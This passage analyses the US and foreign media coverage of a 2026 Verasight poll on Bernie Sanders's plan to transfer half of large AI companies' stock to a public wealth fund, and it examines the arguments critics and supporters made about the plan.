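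InvestmentNews quoted Altman apparently taking the opposite side. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he predicted that AI would shift economic power "from labor to capital" and proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain valuation would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and every adult would receive cash and stock from the fund.

If a company gave the public new shares worth 2.5% of its value each year, its total number of shares would double in about 28 years. If the public kept all of them, it would then own half the company, the same proportion that Sanders wants at once. The two positions attributed to Altman are compatible, since profits can increasingly go to shareholders without most people losing their jobs.

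InvestmentNews also cited a February speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who said that policymakers might have to rethink the social safety net if automation displaced workers faster than new jobs appeared. His remarks support the concern about displacement but do not endorse a stock transfer as the answer. InvestmentNews also noted that public ownership of AI companies was still far from becoming law.

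TechRadar reported no objections. After the poll, it discussed layoffs and rising electricity bills, and mentioned a bipartisan proposal to make AI companies pay for the power their data centers use. All of this context supported the idea that AI companies owed the public something.

The Next Web deserves most credit for warning that the wording of a survey affects its result, and that redistribution is more popular in the abstract than in detail. The warning is right and applies well to Verasight's question, which mentioned no costs. But The Next Web's example was a pollster asking whether companies should be "forced" to transfer stock, which wrongly implied that Verasight had used that word. It then ignored its own warning and concluded that the question was "no longer whether" the public would get a claim on AI's gains but what form the claim would take. One survey question cannot settle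 that, especially one with no opposing argument.

### How "radical a year ago" spread

The most common error was to report one measurement as a trend. The Next Web opened by describing the idea as one that had "sounded radical a year ago". A day later TechRadar reported a "surge in support" in its headline, but the article gave no earlier figure. InvestmentNews wrote beneath its headline that support "grows". By 17 July Cawley's headline, also in TechRadar, was that "more and more US employees" backed the plan, above a summary saying that public support for AI "appears to be running out". This confuses support for the plan with disapproval of AI, because many people who supported the stock transfer did not think that AI companies do more harm than good.

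Verasight measured opinion only once, over two days in June, so its report can't show a surge in support. That would require an earlier survey with the same wording. Even if there were a matching survey from 2025, support would have had to rise by more than about 5 points for the change to exceed the margin of error for two groups of 849.

Support may have grown. People had spent a year reading about layoffs, and Landymore pointed to other polls in which views of AI had become more negative. But a majority might just as well have said yes in 2025 if anyone had asked. Landymore's phrase "once at the fringe of political discourse" is safer because it describes politicians, and an idea can be popular with voters for years while it is on the fringe in Congress. Altman's essay, which InvestmentNews summarized in the same article as its claim of growing support, shows that a version of the idea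 was respectable in Silicon Valley five years earlier.

It is hard to tell how far these outlets copied one another. TechRadar credited CNBC in its first article, and Landymore linked to both CNBC and the press release. Writers can also make this mistake independently, since "now" makes a poll sound like news. The outlets' wording is weak evidence of copying. The Next Web, TechRadar and Landymore all relied on CNBC and used some form of "forcing", while InvestmentNews, which did not mention CNBC, kept "requiring". But Webull's *Bernie Sanders Cites Poll Backing Public Ownership Of AI Companies* also described CNBC's report and used "requiring", so "forcing" may not have come from CNBC.

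One article, Watson's *Why An Ai Wealth Fund Is Suddenly Gaining Mainstream Support*, fairly clearly copies The Next Web's. It is undated and appears on a website with a Brazilian college's address, interrupted by links about a Honda and an audio driver. It follows The Next Web's article nearly point for point, from Senator Ed Markey's AI agenda to the Chinese courts that have ruled against replacing workers with AI. It changes "radical a year ago" to "completely fringe just a year ago" and calls the majority in one poll a "public consensus".

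Watson also falsely reported that Verasight "used the word 'forcing' in its prompt". The Next Web had used that word in a paraphrase of the question, then warned about the wording as if respondents had read it. Watson, apparently working from that discussion, reported the paraphrase as the actual question.

Claims about change spread in much the same way. A writer who has only another news report can copy the 69% correctly and even confirm it against a third report. But to find out that there was no earlier survey, the writer has to open the questionnaire, which had been online since June.

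## Opinion writing for and against the plan

Few opinion writers responded to the poll. Most of the argument about the plan took place in the six weeks between Sanders's essay of 1 June and CNBC's report of 12 July. Many of the critics wrote before Sanders released the text of the bill on 18 June. They could respond only to the essay, and some of their objections don't apply to the bill he introduced.

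### Pieces written after the poll

Gizmodo welcomed the result on 13 July, calling 69% an "astonishing" level of support for what it nicknamed "diet nationalization". It criticized Sanders as too awed by AI and perhaps more credulous about it than many of his fans would like. Someone can doubt that AI will transform the world and still want the public to own half of the companies selling it. If the doubters are right, the shares will be worth much less, but Gizmodo pointed out that the public would not have paid for them.

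Gizmodo added in an aside that the plan would also give the public partial control of the companies. Critics object to this at least as much as to the transfer of wealth, but Verasight did not mention it in its poll question.

*16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) was more cautious. Fortune ran the essay on 31 July, and the site New England Diary reposted it as *Will a federal fund of AI stocks be good for most Americans?* (2026). Schena began with the poll, then discussed the hard choices such a fund would require. But he described the fund as "government-run" and wrote that about 7 in 10 Americans "who were asked this question" had said yes, whereas Verasight had described "a fund owned by the American public". Government ownership does badly in other polls, so fewer people might have said yes to Schena's version.

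The New York Post attacked the plan on 10 July, two days before CNBC's report on the poll, so the article was not a reaction to that report. In *Socialists want to turn AI into a $7B slush fund*, Moynihan (2026) wrote that Sanders claimed the fund would raise $7 billion and distribute "thousands of dollars to every American". Sanders's estimate is $7 trillion, and $7 billion would come to only about $20 per American. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, seems to have made a different mistake on 19 June. The web address of its article refers to $1,000 a month, but Sanders promised $1,000 a year.

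### The charge of fascism

Amirhossein Eshtiaghi made the harshest accusation, calling the bill "fascistic" in Mises Wire. The financial blog ZeroHedge had reposted his article by 2 July.

Eshtiaghi argues that Sanders's bill is fascistic because it would "enable state control over production without formally abolishing the private sector". He compares it to the economies of fascist Italy and Nazi Germany, where many companies stayed in private hands but the state decided what they produced and how. Both regimes justified this by saying that private business should serve the public interest. Sanders says that AI belongs to the people, and his bill would leave AI companies formally private while giving the state a large say in running them. Eshtiaghi adds that Mussolini was a socialist before he was a fascist.

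This definition covers many governments. The Norwegian state owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, count more than twenty companies in which President Trump has bought stakes with public money during his second term. Eshtiaghi would probably accept that his definition is this broad, since he compares Sanders with Trump and wants the state to withdraw from economic life completely. But because the definition fits Norway as well as Nazi Germany, readers can't use it to judge how dangerous the bill is.

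People living under fascism found state control hard to resist because they had no independent courts, free press or fair elections. The bill would abolish none of these. It also wouldn't let the state dictate production, because the fund could block proposals but couldn't pass them alone.

Eshtiaghi also gets some of the history wrong when he writes that the Nazis "nationalized nearly half of the economy". *Against the Mainstream* (2010), a study of privatization in 1930s Germany by the economist Germà Bel, found that the regime transferred state holdings in banks, steel and shipping to private owners when no other Western government was doing so systematically. The Nazis did found some state companies, and they tightly controlled private ones by regulating prices, rationing raw materials and placing military orders. Mussolini's Italy is closer to Eshtiaghi's description, because its state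 holding company, IRI, took over a large part of Italian industry from failing banks.

This correction makes Nazi Germany a better example of state control over private companies but a worse parallel for the bill. The Nazis sold shares and controlled companies by decree, whereas Sanders wants the government to acquire shares and influence companies by voting those shares.

Elsewhere on the right, the Washington Examiner called the plan authoritarian on 9 June in *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* (2026). R Street, a free-market think tank, compared it to Soviet planning ministries in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, which was online by 22 June. Both mentioned that Sanders had earlier proposed a national moratorium on building data centers. R Street found it strange that he expected $7 trillion from an industry whose growth he was trying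 to stop. That criticism is fair, because his estimate relies on current share prices, which a moratorium would probably lower.

### Surveillance and political power

Eshtiaghi also warns that a state that owned AI companies could collect their users' data "freely and without any obstacles". Shareholders aren't entitled to read customers' conversations, and the companies would still have to obey privacy law. But the fund's board members could press a company to cooperate with the government, and people tell chatbots a great deal. Eshtiaghi is more convincing when he reminds the left that this power would go to whoever won the next election.

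Some on the left had already made that point. The economist Dean Baker admires Sanders, but in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, which was online by 9 June, he asked why any progressive would want to give Trump more power over private business. Baker answered the objection that Trump is an aberration by noting that Americans had elected him twice. Blake (2026) took a similar view from further left. *Bernie Sanders’ AI “sovereign wealth fund”*, his 12 June article for the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, warned that the plan would seat "the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies" in the companies' boardrooms.

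Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two law professors who wrote after the bill came out, reply that an independent, bipartisan commission modeled on the Federal Reserve would hold the shares. They say the bill puts their own proposal into practice, so they are not neutral. The commission would put some distance between the White House and the companies, but one party could still hold four of its seven seats.

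The two professors also argue that the government already puts pressure on AI companies without owning them. They cite the executive branch directives that forced Anthropic to abruptly take its Fable model offline, and they think a fund with public rules would be more predictable than private deals with the White House. It probably would be, but the bill would leave the government's existing powers in place, and a hostile administration could use them along with the fund.

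Baker's alternative avoids the problem by collecting the corporate income tax in non-voting stock. At a 25% tax rate, a company would hand over 25% of its shares, and the government would then receive a quarter of whatever the company paid to its shareholders. A company could not easily hide profits from the government without also hiding them from its other shareholders. But the public would have no say in how the companies behave, and having that say is one of Sanders's main reasons for public ownership.

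Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026), from 2 June, also raised the risk that the fund's money could be misused, and listed abuses of state funds in Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Eshtiaghi also cited Russia, which has drawn on its fund to pay for the war in Ukraine. These cases mostly show what authoritarian governments do with any money they control. Reason conceded that an American fund was unlikely to be used so badly.

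Alaska is a more useful warning. Reason noted that payments from the state's fund vary from year to year because the state government takes money from the fund for its own budget. Congress would have to approve payments from the AI fund, so it could also spend the money on other things.

Reason and Blake both brought up Norway's annual limit on government spending from its fund, now 3% of the fund's value. Reason used it to show that Norway is stricter than Sanders's essay suggests, while Blake called it a tool of austerity that Norwegian governments break when they want to pay for war or rescue businesses. Sanders's bill would allow 5%. With a 3% limit, a $7 trillion fund would pay about $620 a person instead of $1,030.

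### Property and training data

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, another response to the June essay, argued that the plan would violate the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation.

Supporters reply that the transfer would be a tax, and that governments don't compensate people for taxes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that a tax doesn't have to be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back into the Chesapeake Bay to help new oysters grow. The Court treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and the two professors think company stock fits the same description. The case is good evidence that a government can collect a tax in goods, but much weaker support for a tax that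 takes half of a company's votes, because collecting shells gave Maryland no control over the oyster packers.

The socialist magazine Jacobin published *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) in late June, after Sanders had released the bill. The article rejected objections from both AI skeptics and opponents of public ownership. The first of its three reasons for the plan was that AI companies had trained their models on content that everyone else produced, and would enjoy a windfall if they paid nothing for it.

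The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* calls this a sweeping claim about who owns the value that AI creates. Eshtiaghi compares it to saying that potatoes belong to the people, so the state should seize half of all farmland. The comparison leaves out whether the companies paid for what they used, which is the point in dispute. Farmers buy their seed potatoes, but Sanders says AI companies mostly paid nothing for their training data.

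Even if Sanders is right about that, his argument doesn't explain why the public should get 50% of the industry rather than 5% or 80%. The people who wrote the training data live all over the world, but only Americans would receive the dividend. The argument also has little to do with companies that make chips or robots, which the bill would tax at the same rate. Reason objected on 19 June that the tax would hit Dell, Nvidia and Tesla, whose businesses are older than OpenAI's. Sanders would need another justification for taxing those companies, perhaps that they have profited from a boom that depended on other people's work.

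Sanders's plan differs from the existing funds he cites, since neither Norway nor Alaska took shares from private companies. The Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center, draws the same contrast with Canada's public pension fund, which invests compulsory contributions from workers and employers.

### Investment and innovation

The main economic objection is that people will invest less in AI if the government takes half of what they build. R Street argues that AI systems, unlike oil, "are not just there for the taking; they must be created", and that seizing them will discourage anyone from making more. It also says the tax would take money that unprofitable companies need. It puts OpenAI's operating losses in 2025 at 160%, presumably of revenue, and says a tax on gross receipts would leave the company unable to reinvest.

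That last claim is a misreading. The bill uses gross receipts to decide which companies owe the tax, but those companies would pay it in new shares. The tax would not reduce OpenAI's cash, and the company could still spend all of it on research.

R Street missed a better version of its argument. Companies that lose money have to keep raising more, often by selling new shares, and the bill would require them to give the fund additional stock each time to keep the public's stake at half. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and the fund and private shareholders each own half. The company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center worth exactly what it cost, so it is now worth $110 billion. The fund must still own half, or $55 billion. The new investors hold the $10 billion of stock they bought, which leaves the original private shareholders with $45 billion, down from $50 billion.

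Those shareholders have lost $5 billion on an investment that broke even for the company. To get back to $50 billion, they would need the data center to be worth $20 billion, twice its cost, and many worthwhile projects would fall short of that. If the company borrowed the $10 billion instead, the fund and the private shareholders would share the debt equally, and no one would lose anything on a project that broke even. The bill would therefore push AI companies toward debt, and debt makes a company more likely to fail in a downturn.

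Reason was more concerned about the government's votes. It warned that breakthroughs such as earlier detection of breast cancer would come more slowly if every advance in AI needed government approval, "as Sanders proposes". Sanders had proposed letting the government block harmful decisions. That is a weaker power than requiring approval for each advance, though a cautious commission might use it often.

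Reason also argued that AI already benefits most Americans, because the average balance in a 401(k), the standard American workplace retirement account, had risen 11% in a year. It did not say how much of that rise was due to AI. If much of it was, diluting AI stocks would cost those savers money. But the average does not show how unevenly stock ownership is spread among Americans. People with no retirement account gained nothing from the rise and would still receive the dividend.

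Eshtiaghi fears that the largest AI companies might welcome the government as a shareholder. They could ask it for protection from new competitors or a ban on foreign AI systems, arguing that the public would lose money if the companies lost customers. R Street's Adam Thierer told Reason that the bill was "the most hideous form of crony capitalism".

This risk is real, and Baker gives a good example of how it might work. He expects Chinese AI to be competitive and probably much cheaper, and he wants the US to let it in so that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg face competition. A government that owned half of their AI companies would find it harder to let Chinese AI in.

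### A government that profits from AI

The labor journalist Hamilton Nolan is as worried about AI as Sanders is, but thinks the fund would make the public less willing to restrain it. *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, which he wrote in the days before 14 June, lists four fears on the left: AI might concentrate wealth, destroy jobs, weaken people's ability to think for themselves, or become superintelligent and escape human control. A public stake would ease the first by halving the owners' potential wealth. But AI companies make more money by automating work and spreading their products into schools and creative life, so Nolan expects people who think of themselves as investors to care less about the other three.

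He compares this to union pension funds, which depend on the profits of companies that fight unions. He also argues that the fund is unnecessary, because a government that issues its own currency can pay people whatever Congress approves, with inflation as the only limit. He concedes that a visible fund might protect the payments politically, just as people's sense of having paid into Social Security protects its benefits.

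The small sums make Nolan's argument about individuals less persuasive. If AI stocks rose by 10%, each person's yearly payment would rise by about $100, less than most full-time workers earn in a day. Few people would accept a threat to their jobs for that. But Nolan's concern is partly about what people would believe, and a person can identify with a company's success without having much money in it.

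Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argued in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Guardian, 8 June 2026) that the government would have a much larger financial interest in AI companies than any one citizen, and would be tempted to relax regulations and suppress competition. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake in Nvidia would also double in value, and they expected the fund's managers to promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

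Nathan Sanders and Schneier cite Norway as a precedent. Its fund owns large stakes in oil companies but has apparently not steered them toward greener policies. Norway's fund is a poor test of the plan, though. Blake notes that it invests only abroad and holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, which gives it far less influence over most companies than half of the votes would. Nathan Sanders and Schneier also say that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its action on climate change. This comparison is stronger, but a country can depend on an industry for taxes as well as dividends.

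Both pieces came out before the bill, which deals with part of the objection by directing the commission to vote for worker welfare and public safety even where that would conflict with profits. This fits the second of Jacobin's three reasons for the plan, that voting shares would let the government steer companies' decisions for the good of society. Jacobin's third reason was that the public would receive the gains, as dividends or as money for the welfare state.

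The second and third reasons conflict, since putting safety ahead of profits leaves less to pay out. R Street, writing after the bill's release, explained this problem more clearly than earlier critics had. It predicted that a president who had promised voters a yearly payment would want the companies to deliver it, especially before an election, and might push them into shortsighted decisions.

### Publicly built AI and other alternatives

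Nathan Sanders and Schneier would separate the two goals. They would raise money with a tax on AI, such as the tax on data centers' electricity use that Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed. They would influence how companies behave by having public institutions build their own AI models, an idea they call an AI Public Option. Private companies would then have to match the public model's standards or risk losing customers.

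Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public servants and university researchers built with properly licensed data and an existing public supercomputer. They consider it far better than the leading commercial models on transparency and respect for copyright, but admit that it doesn't seriously compete on performance. That is a serious weakness in the proposal, because a public model can only put pressure on OpenAI if OpenAI's customers are willing to use it. Building one that good would cost a great deal, and governments would have to keep spending to stay competitive.

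Nolan also wants to regulate AI companies and tax them heavily. Supporters of the tax don't discuss the risk that a government relying on the revenue would also lose money if the industry shrank. A tax is still safer in one respect, because citizens would not receive a yearly check from AI companies and so would have less reason to see the companies' success as their own.

Baker doubts that the problem is as large as Sanders believes. He argues that output per hour should be rising if AI were replacing many workers, but productivity growth had been very weak for two quarters. Blake cites nearly 400,000 job cuts that US employers announced in the first five months of 2026, with AI the reason they gave most often. Employers may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales, so their explanations are weaker evidence than productivity figures, though two quarters of figures don't prove much either.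 Both writers want a shorter working week if AI makes workers more productive.

They disagree on almost everything else. Blake wants workers to take over the technology companies and run them as public utilities. He thinks Sanders's plan would make the government a junior partner of the billionaires and leave workers owning nothing.

On 25 August Jacobin published Peter Dorman's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), which proposed a different alternative to state ownership. Dorman would place AI under purpose trusts, in which trustees hold a company for a stated purpose rather than for its owners' profit. Different trusts could pursue different purposes, so no single commission would decide what AI was for. That would reduce the danger of giving one government too much power, which Eshtiaghi and Baker both raise as an objection.

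### The risk of a bailout

Blake mainly argues that the plan would prepare the way for a government rescue of the AI companies. They have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and investors have priced their shares on the assumption of profits that may never arrive. A government that owned half of the stock would have a strong financial interest in preventing a collapse. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, similarly warned in the conservative Washington Examiner on 30 June that the plan would give the government an incentive to make sure the companies never failed.

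R Street explains how expecting a rescue can do harm by creating what economists call moral hazard. Lenders and shareholders who think the government will cover their losses have less reason to watch what a company does with their money, so managers can take larger risks. Private investors keep the profits if those risks pay off, and taxpayers cover the losses if they don't.

Sanders says that his fund would not bail out failing companies, but R Street doubts that investors would believe him. It cites the government-sponsored enterprises, which include the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their bonds stated that the US government did not guarantee them, but the government stepped in when the companies got into trouble. The example also shows that a government doesn't need to own a company to rescue it, because private shareholders owned Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until the 2008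 crisis.

A public stake would probably add little pressure to save a single company. By Sanders's figures, Anthropic would make up about 7% of the fund, so its complete failure would cut the yearly payment by roughly $70 a person. But a crash across the whole industry could halve the payments just as people were losing jobs and savings, and Congress would come under heavy pressure to support the companies. Private shareholders would then receive about half the benefit of any government support, unless the government demanded more stock in return.

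Baker thinks such a crash is likely. At its peak, Nvidia was worth about 20% of US GDP, while Microsoft reached less than 6% in the technology bubble of the late 1990s. He concludes that the fund would end up giving money to Musk, Zuckerberg and other billionaires. The transfer itself would take half of their AI stock and pay them nothing for it, so his prediction would come true only if a rescue followed.

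Several of these critics also find it suspicious that Trump and Sam Altman have shown interest in a public stake. Nathan Sanders and Schneier think AI billionaires expect to get back more in favorable policies than they give up in stock. But Altman objected to the 50% figure, and his interest in a smaller stake doesn't show that he would gain from the bill. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that the voluntary stakes Trump and Altman prefer would carry no votes and would serve as bribes for stalling regulation. Even if they are wrong about the bribes, a company is more likely to get something in return for shares it can refuse to give.

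### What a favorable poll can answer

A few of the objections are claims about public opinion. Moynihan wrote that "sensible people" don't want the federal government to play a larger role in distributing wealth. In Verasight's poll, 69% supported a very large redistribution, which is evidence against her claim if "sensible people" includes most Americans. But the low support for government ownership in the CNBC All-America poll suggests she may be right about the government's role.

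The poll has some bearing on the charge of authoritarianism, because a government is not forcing a policy on voters if most of them want it. But majorities can support authoritarian measures, and the Takings Clause exists partly to protect owners from majorities. If the bill violates the clause, only a constitutional amendment could make it lawful, however many voters support it.

Nolan's argument is also about public opinion, but it concerns opinion after the fund began paying people, so a poll taken beforehand can't refute it. A survey could partly test it by telling half of the respondents that they would receive $1,000 a year from AI companies, then asking everyone how strictly the government should regulate those companies. If the first group wanted weaker rules, that would be some evidence for Nolan's fear. The public has no special knowledge of whether investors would leave or Congress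 would rescue a failing industry.

Verasight's question could not settle the disagreements on the left either, because it covered only one plan. Someone who preferred Baker's non-voting shares might still have said yes to Sanders's proposal as better than nothing. Someone who agreed with Blake might have said no because the proposal left the other half with the billionaires, and Verasight would have counted that person alongside the libertarians.

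## Coverage in Sweden and other countries

The poll got little attention outside the English-speaking world. One Swedish and one French site covered it, as did the Spanish-language technology site WWWhat's New and Al Bawaba, a Jordanian news site that publishes in English and Arabic. Other outlets may also have covered it. These four seem to have relied on English-language news reports rather than doing original reporting on the survey.

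### Sweden

Stenlund's article on the business site Realtid mainly summarizes Futurism's report, crediting it and linking to a copy on Yahoo News. It doesn't give the number of respondents or the survey dates, and it names Verasight only in the last paragraph.

Stenlund begins by saying that most Americans want the state to take control of a large part of the AI industry's value, but Verasight's question did not mention control. Stenlund also calls the fund *statlig*, or state-owned, though that word is hard to avoid because *statlig förmögenhetsfond* is a common Swedish term for a sovereign wealth fund. The word probably alarmed Swedish readers less than "government-owned" would alarm Americans, since the Swedish state owns the mining company LKAB and the power company Vattenfall outright.

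The article's clearest mistake is that it implies the same people answered twice, before and after learning that Sanders was behind the proposal. Stenlund gives both the 69% and the 64%, but writes that support remains when respondents find out who is behind the proposal, and that 64% are then "still" (*fortfarande*) positive. Verasight asked each person only once, and the 64% comes from a separate half of the sample that saw Sanders's name.

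If the same 849 people had answered both versions, a fall from 69% to 64% would mean that at least 5% of them had changed their minds on seeing the name. Even if one in five had switched sides in either direction, the margin of error on the fall would be about 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for Verasight's two separate groups, so the fall would clearly be more than chance. But people often want to seem consistent when they are asked a question twice, which would probably have hidden some of the name's effect. Verasight's design avoids that problem but makes the comparison less certain.

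Stenlund also gives an odd account of the fund's purpose. He writes that the money would soften AI's economic and social effects, for example by compensating for lost jobs, but he leaves out the yearly payment of about $1,000 to everyone. A laid-off programmer would get the same check as a billionaire, so the plan is a poor substitute for unemployment insurance.

Stenlund correctly gives the size of Sanders's $7 trillion fund as 7,000 *miljarder* (thousand millions). The figure is easy to mistranslate because the Swedish word *trillion* means a million times as much as the English one.

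Like several English-language writers, Stenlund attributes the result to growing worry about AI. He refers to unnamed earlier surveys about jobs, energy use and the environment. Realtid's other coverage that day was less gloomy about jobs. It reported that four experts had told a US House committee that small American companies investing in AI were hiring more people.

The best part of the article is its account of the opposition. Stenlund reports that even some people who want stricter regulation of AI dislike the plan, because a government that owned much of the industry would have a financial reason to favor the companies instead of regulating them. He doesn't name these critics, but Hamilton Nolan, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier had all made that argument in June. Stenlund leaves out property rights and investment, which The Next Web had focused on. That is a strange omission for a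 business site, because many Swedes own shares in companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia through their pension funds, and the bill would dilute those shares.

Stenlund's article ends by saying that Verasight's chief executive, Benjamin Leff, believes the survey shows broad public support for more state oversight and control of the AI industry. CNBC reported a remark by Leff about distributing the industry's gains. Leff may well have said both, and Verasight's results on safety testing would support the claim about oversight. But Stenlund doesn't report those results, so his readers would have assumed that Leff was talking about the stock transfer.

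Stenlund doesn't discuss whether the bill could pass or draw a comparison with Sweden, which once came close to trying something similar. In 1976 the country's main trade union federation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner. Every year, larger companies would have issued new shares worth 20% of their profits to funds controlled by the unions. A company whose annual profits were 10% of its value would have handed over 2% a year. The funds would have owned half of such a company after about 35 years, whereas Sanders wants to transfer half in one step.

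Sweden's parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, after business owners marched against it in Stockholm, and a center-right government abolished the funds in the early 1990s. Many older readers of Realtid would have remembered the dispute, and would have learned more from it about the likely resistance to Sanders's bill than from another American poll.

### Jordan

Al Bawaba published *Americans looking to seize wealth from AI industry* (2026) on the morning of 15 July, about 20 hours after Futurism's article and under a very similar headline. The site filed it under business news, but much of it is comment. Its author, Pshemaf Choiaqo, writes that it is "not hard to see why" Americans dislike a technology that threatens their jobs, damages the environment, raises their energy bills and depends on stolen writing and art.

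Choiaqo reports the "whopping" 69% but not the 64%. He also writes that a poll shows most Americans have a negative view of AI. Other polls have found that, but he names only Verasight's, in which well under half of respondents said AI companies do more harm than good.

The photograph at the top creates a similar confusion. It shows a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on 11 July that passed the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Someone can want both to halt the race and to have the public own half of the companies in it, but the two aims are in tension, as R Street had pointed out about Sanders's own proposals.

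Choiaqo also cites as evidence of "AI fatigue" a decision he says New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani made to ban new AI data centers in the city. One mayor's policy is weak evidence of national opinion, and Verasight did not ask about it in the stock transfer question.

Choiaqo accurately describes the tax itself as a one-time 50% tax on stock that would create a fund of about $7 trillion. He doesn't mention the yearly payment or the bill's chances of becoming law.

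He also says nothing about the Middle East, though the region has some of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds. Investors backed by Abu Dhabi and Qatar have bought stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and the bill would dilute whatever they still hold. He complains about stolen writing but doesn't mention that the fund would pay Jordanian writers nothing.

### France and the Spanish-language report

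The French site Developpez.com, which is aimed at software developers, had covered the poll by 16 July. The headline of its article, *Une enquête révèle que 69 % des Américains sont désormais favorables* (2026), describes the policy that 69% of Americans supposedly favor as a 50% tax on the wealth that the AI industry generates.

That sounds like a tax on profits, which is a very different policy. If a company is worth $100 billion and earns $4 billion a year, a 50% tax on its profits would cost it $2 billion in cash every year. Sanders's tax would take no cash, only a one-time issue of new shares equal to half of the company. In the statement that Gizmodo quotes, Sanders describes the tax as "not on profits, but on stock."

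The summary accompanying the headline correctly describes the policy as a transfer of half of the large AI companies' shares to a public sovereign fund. It also calls the measure radical and says it is meant to make up for lost jobs and environmental damage, neither of which was in Verasight's question. It presents the majority as supporters of Sanders's own bill, though the 69% had not been told that the senator was Sanders.

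WWWhat's New reported the story in Spanish, drawing on The Next Web's article *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). That article relied on CNBC's account of Verasight's result.

### Greece and Italy

Greek sites covered Sanders's plan but apparently not the poll. iGuRu.gr, a technology site in Athens, published *Sanders* (2026) on 18 June, within hours of the bill, with a headline describing a plan for Americans to get $7 trillion from AI. Verasight had only just begun its fieldwork, so there was no poll result to report.

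The culture and news magazine LiFO followed on 2 July with *Ο Μπέρνι Σάντερς ζητά οι πολίτες να πάρουν μερίδιο από τα κέρδη* (2026) ("Bernie Sanders calls for citizens to take a share of the profits"). Verasight had already published the 69% figure online, but CNBC did not report it for another ten days. LiFO returned to the subject because OpenAI was reportedly discussing a 5% stake for the US government, and the magazine presented Sanders's fund as a much more radical alternative.

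Both articles are reactions to the plan, not coverage of the poll. Greek reports of the 69% figure are hard to find, perhaps because the plan was no longer new in mid-July and an American opinion poll gave editors little reason to explain the plan again.

There also seems to have been little or no press coverage in Italy. Futurism's headline reached Italian and French discussion forums in an English post copied from another forum, and such copies can make a story look more international than it is.

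### The words that traveled

Landymore's Futurism headline, which referred to "seizing wealth from AI industry", seems to have influenced coverage abroad more than CNBC's report did. Al Bawaba used nearly the same words, and Developpez.com's summary used *saisie*, French for "seizure". Stenlund's headline used *tvinga till sig*, which means taking something by force or pressure. Readers in three countries therefore saw the proposal described more harshly than it had been to the people who supported it.

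Some English-language coverage mistakenly attributed the poll result to employees rather than adults, but the mistake mostly did not spread. Al Bawaba embedded a post that CNBC had published on X on 13 July, which attributed the result to "U.S. employees" but in the next sentence described a survey of 1,690 adults. CNBC is therefore the likely source of the same mistake in Human Resources Director and Futurism. The post also claimed that these employees wanted to hold corporations "more accountable", which the stock transfer question had not asked about.

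Choiaqo, Stenlund and the French headline all refer to Americans instead. They were probably following Landymore's headline, which has "Americans" where the article beneath it wrongly has "US employees". If so, they also took the word "seizing" from that headline.

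## Politicians' responses and the bill's prospects

Bernie Sanders cited the poll on Monday 13 July, the day after CNBC reported it. He wrote on X that "69% of Americans support my bill", according to Webull's *Bernie Sanders Says 69% of Americans Back His Plan for Public Ownership*. The 69% came from the version without his name, but support was still 64% in the version that named him.

Describing the poll result as support for "my bill" was a bigger exaggeration than the number cited. Both versions of Verasight's question left out the bill's commission, break-up of companies and yearly payment, so respondents had approved only of the stock transfer.

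The figure was probably more useful to Sanders on the campaign trail than in the Senate. He had indicated in June that he would make AI ownership and inequality a central theme of his campaigning, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). Other candidates were also raising the issue, including Mallory McMorrow, running for the Senate in Michigan, and Alex Bores, running for the House in New York.

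Below Sanders's post, Webull lists how other public figures "react" to the plan. The best-known of these remarks date from June, though a reader in July could easily have taken them for responses to the poll. Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump supported government stakes in the major AI companies, held in something like a sovereign wealth fund. Elon Musk said it would be better to send people cash. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, commented almost two weeks before Verasight began its fieldwork.

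### David Sacks and the "stupidity tax"

Sacks wrote on 5 June that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) explains that Sacks meant the stupidity of AI executives, especially Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Sacks blamed them for frightening the public with predictions of mass job loss while failing to explain what AI was good for. The two had begun to retract those predictions, but Sacks thought the damage was done.

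He also said that the plan appealed even to conservatives, which Verasight's figures for Republicans later partly supported. Verasight's other results fit his explanation less well. Many supporters of the stock transfer thought that AI companies did at least as much good as harm, so fear of AI can't fully explain its popularity.

Despite his sympathy, Sacks opposed the plan. He warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. Many conservatives oppose a central bank digital currency, which is electronic money issued by the government, because officials could use it to monitor and restrict what people buy. Sacks argued that a "central government AI" would be worse because it could rewrite history, spy on Americans on a large scale and make access to services depend on approved behavior.

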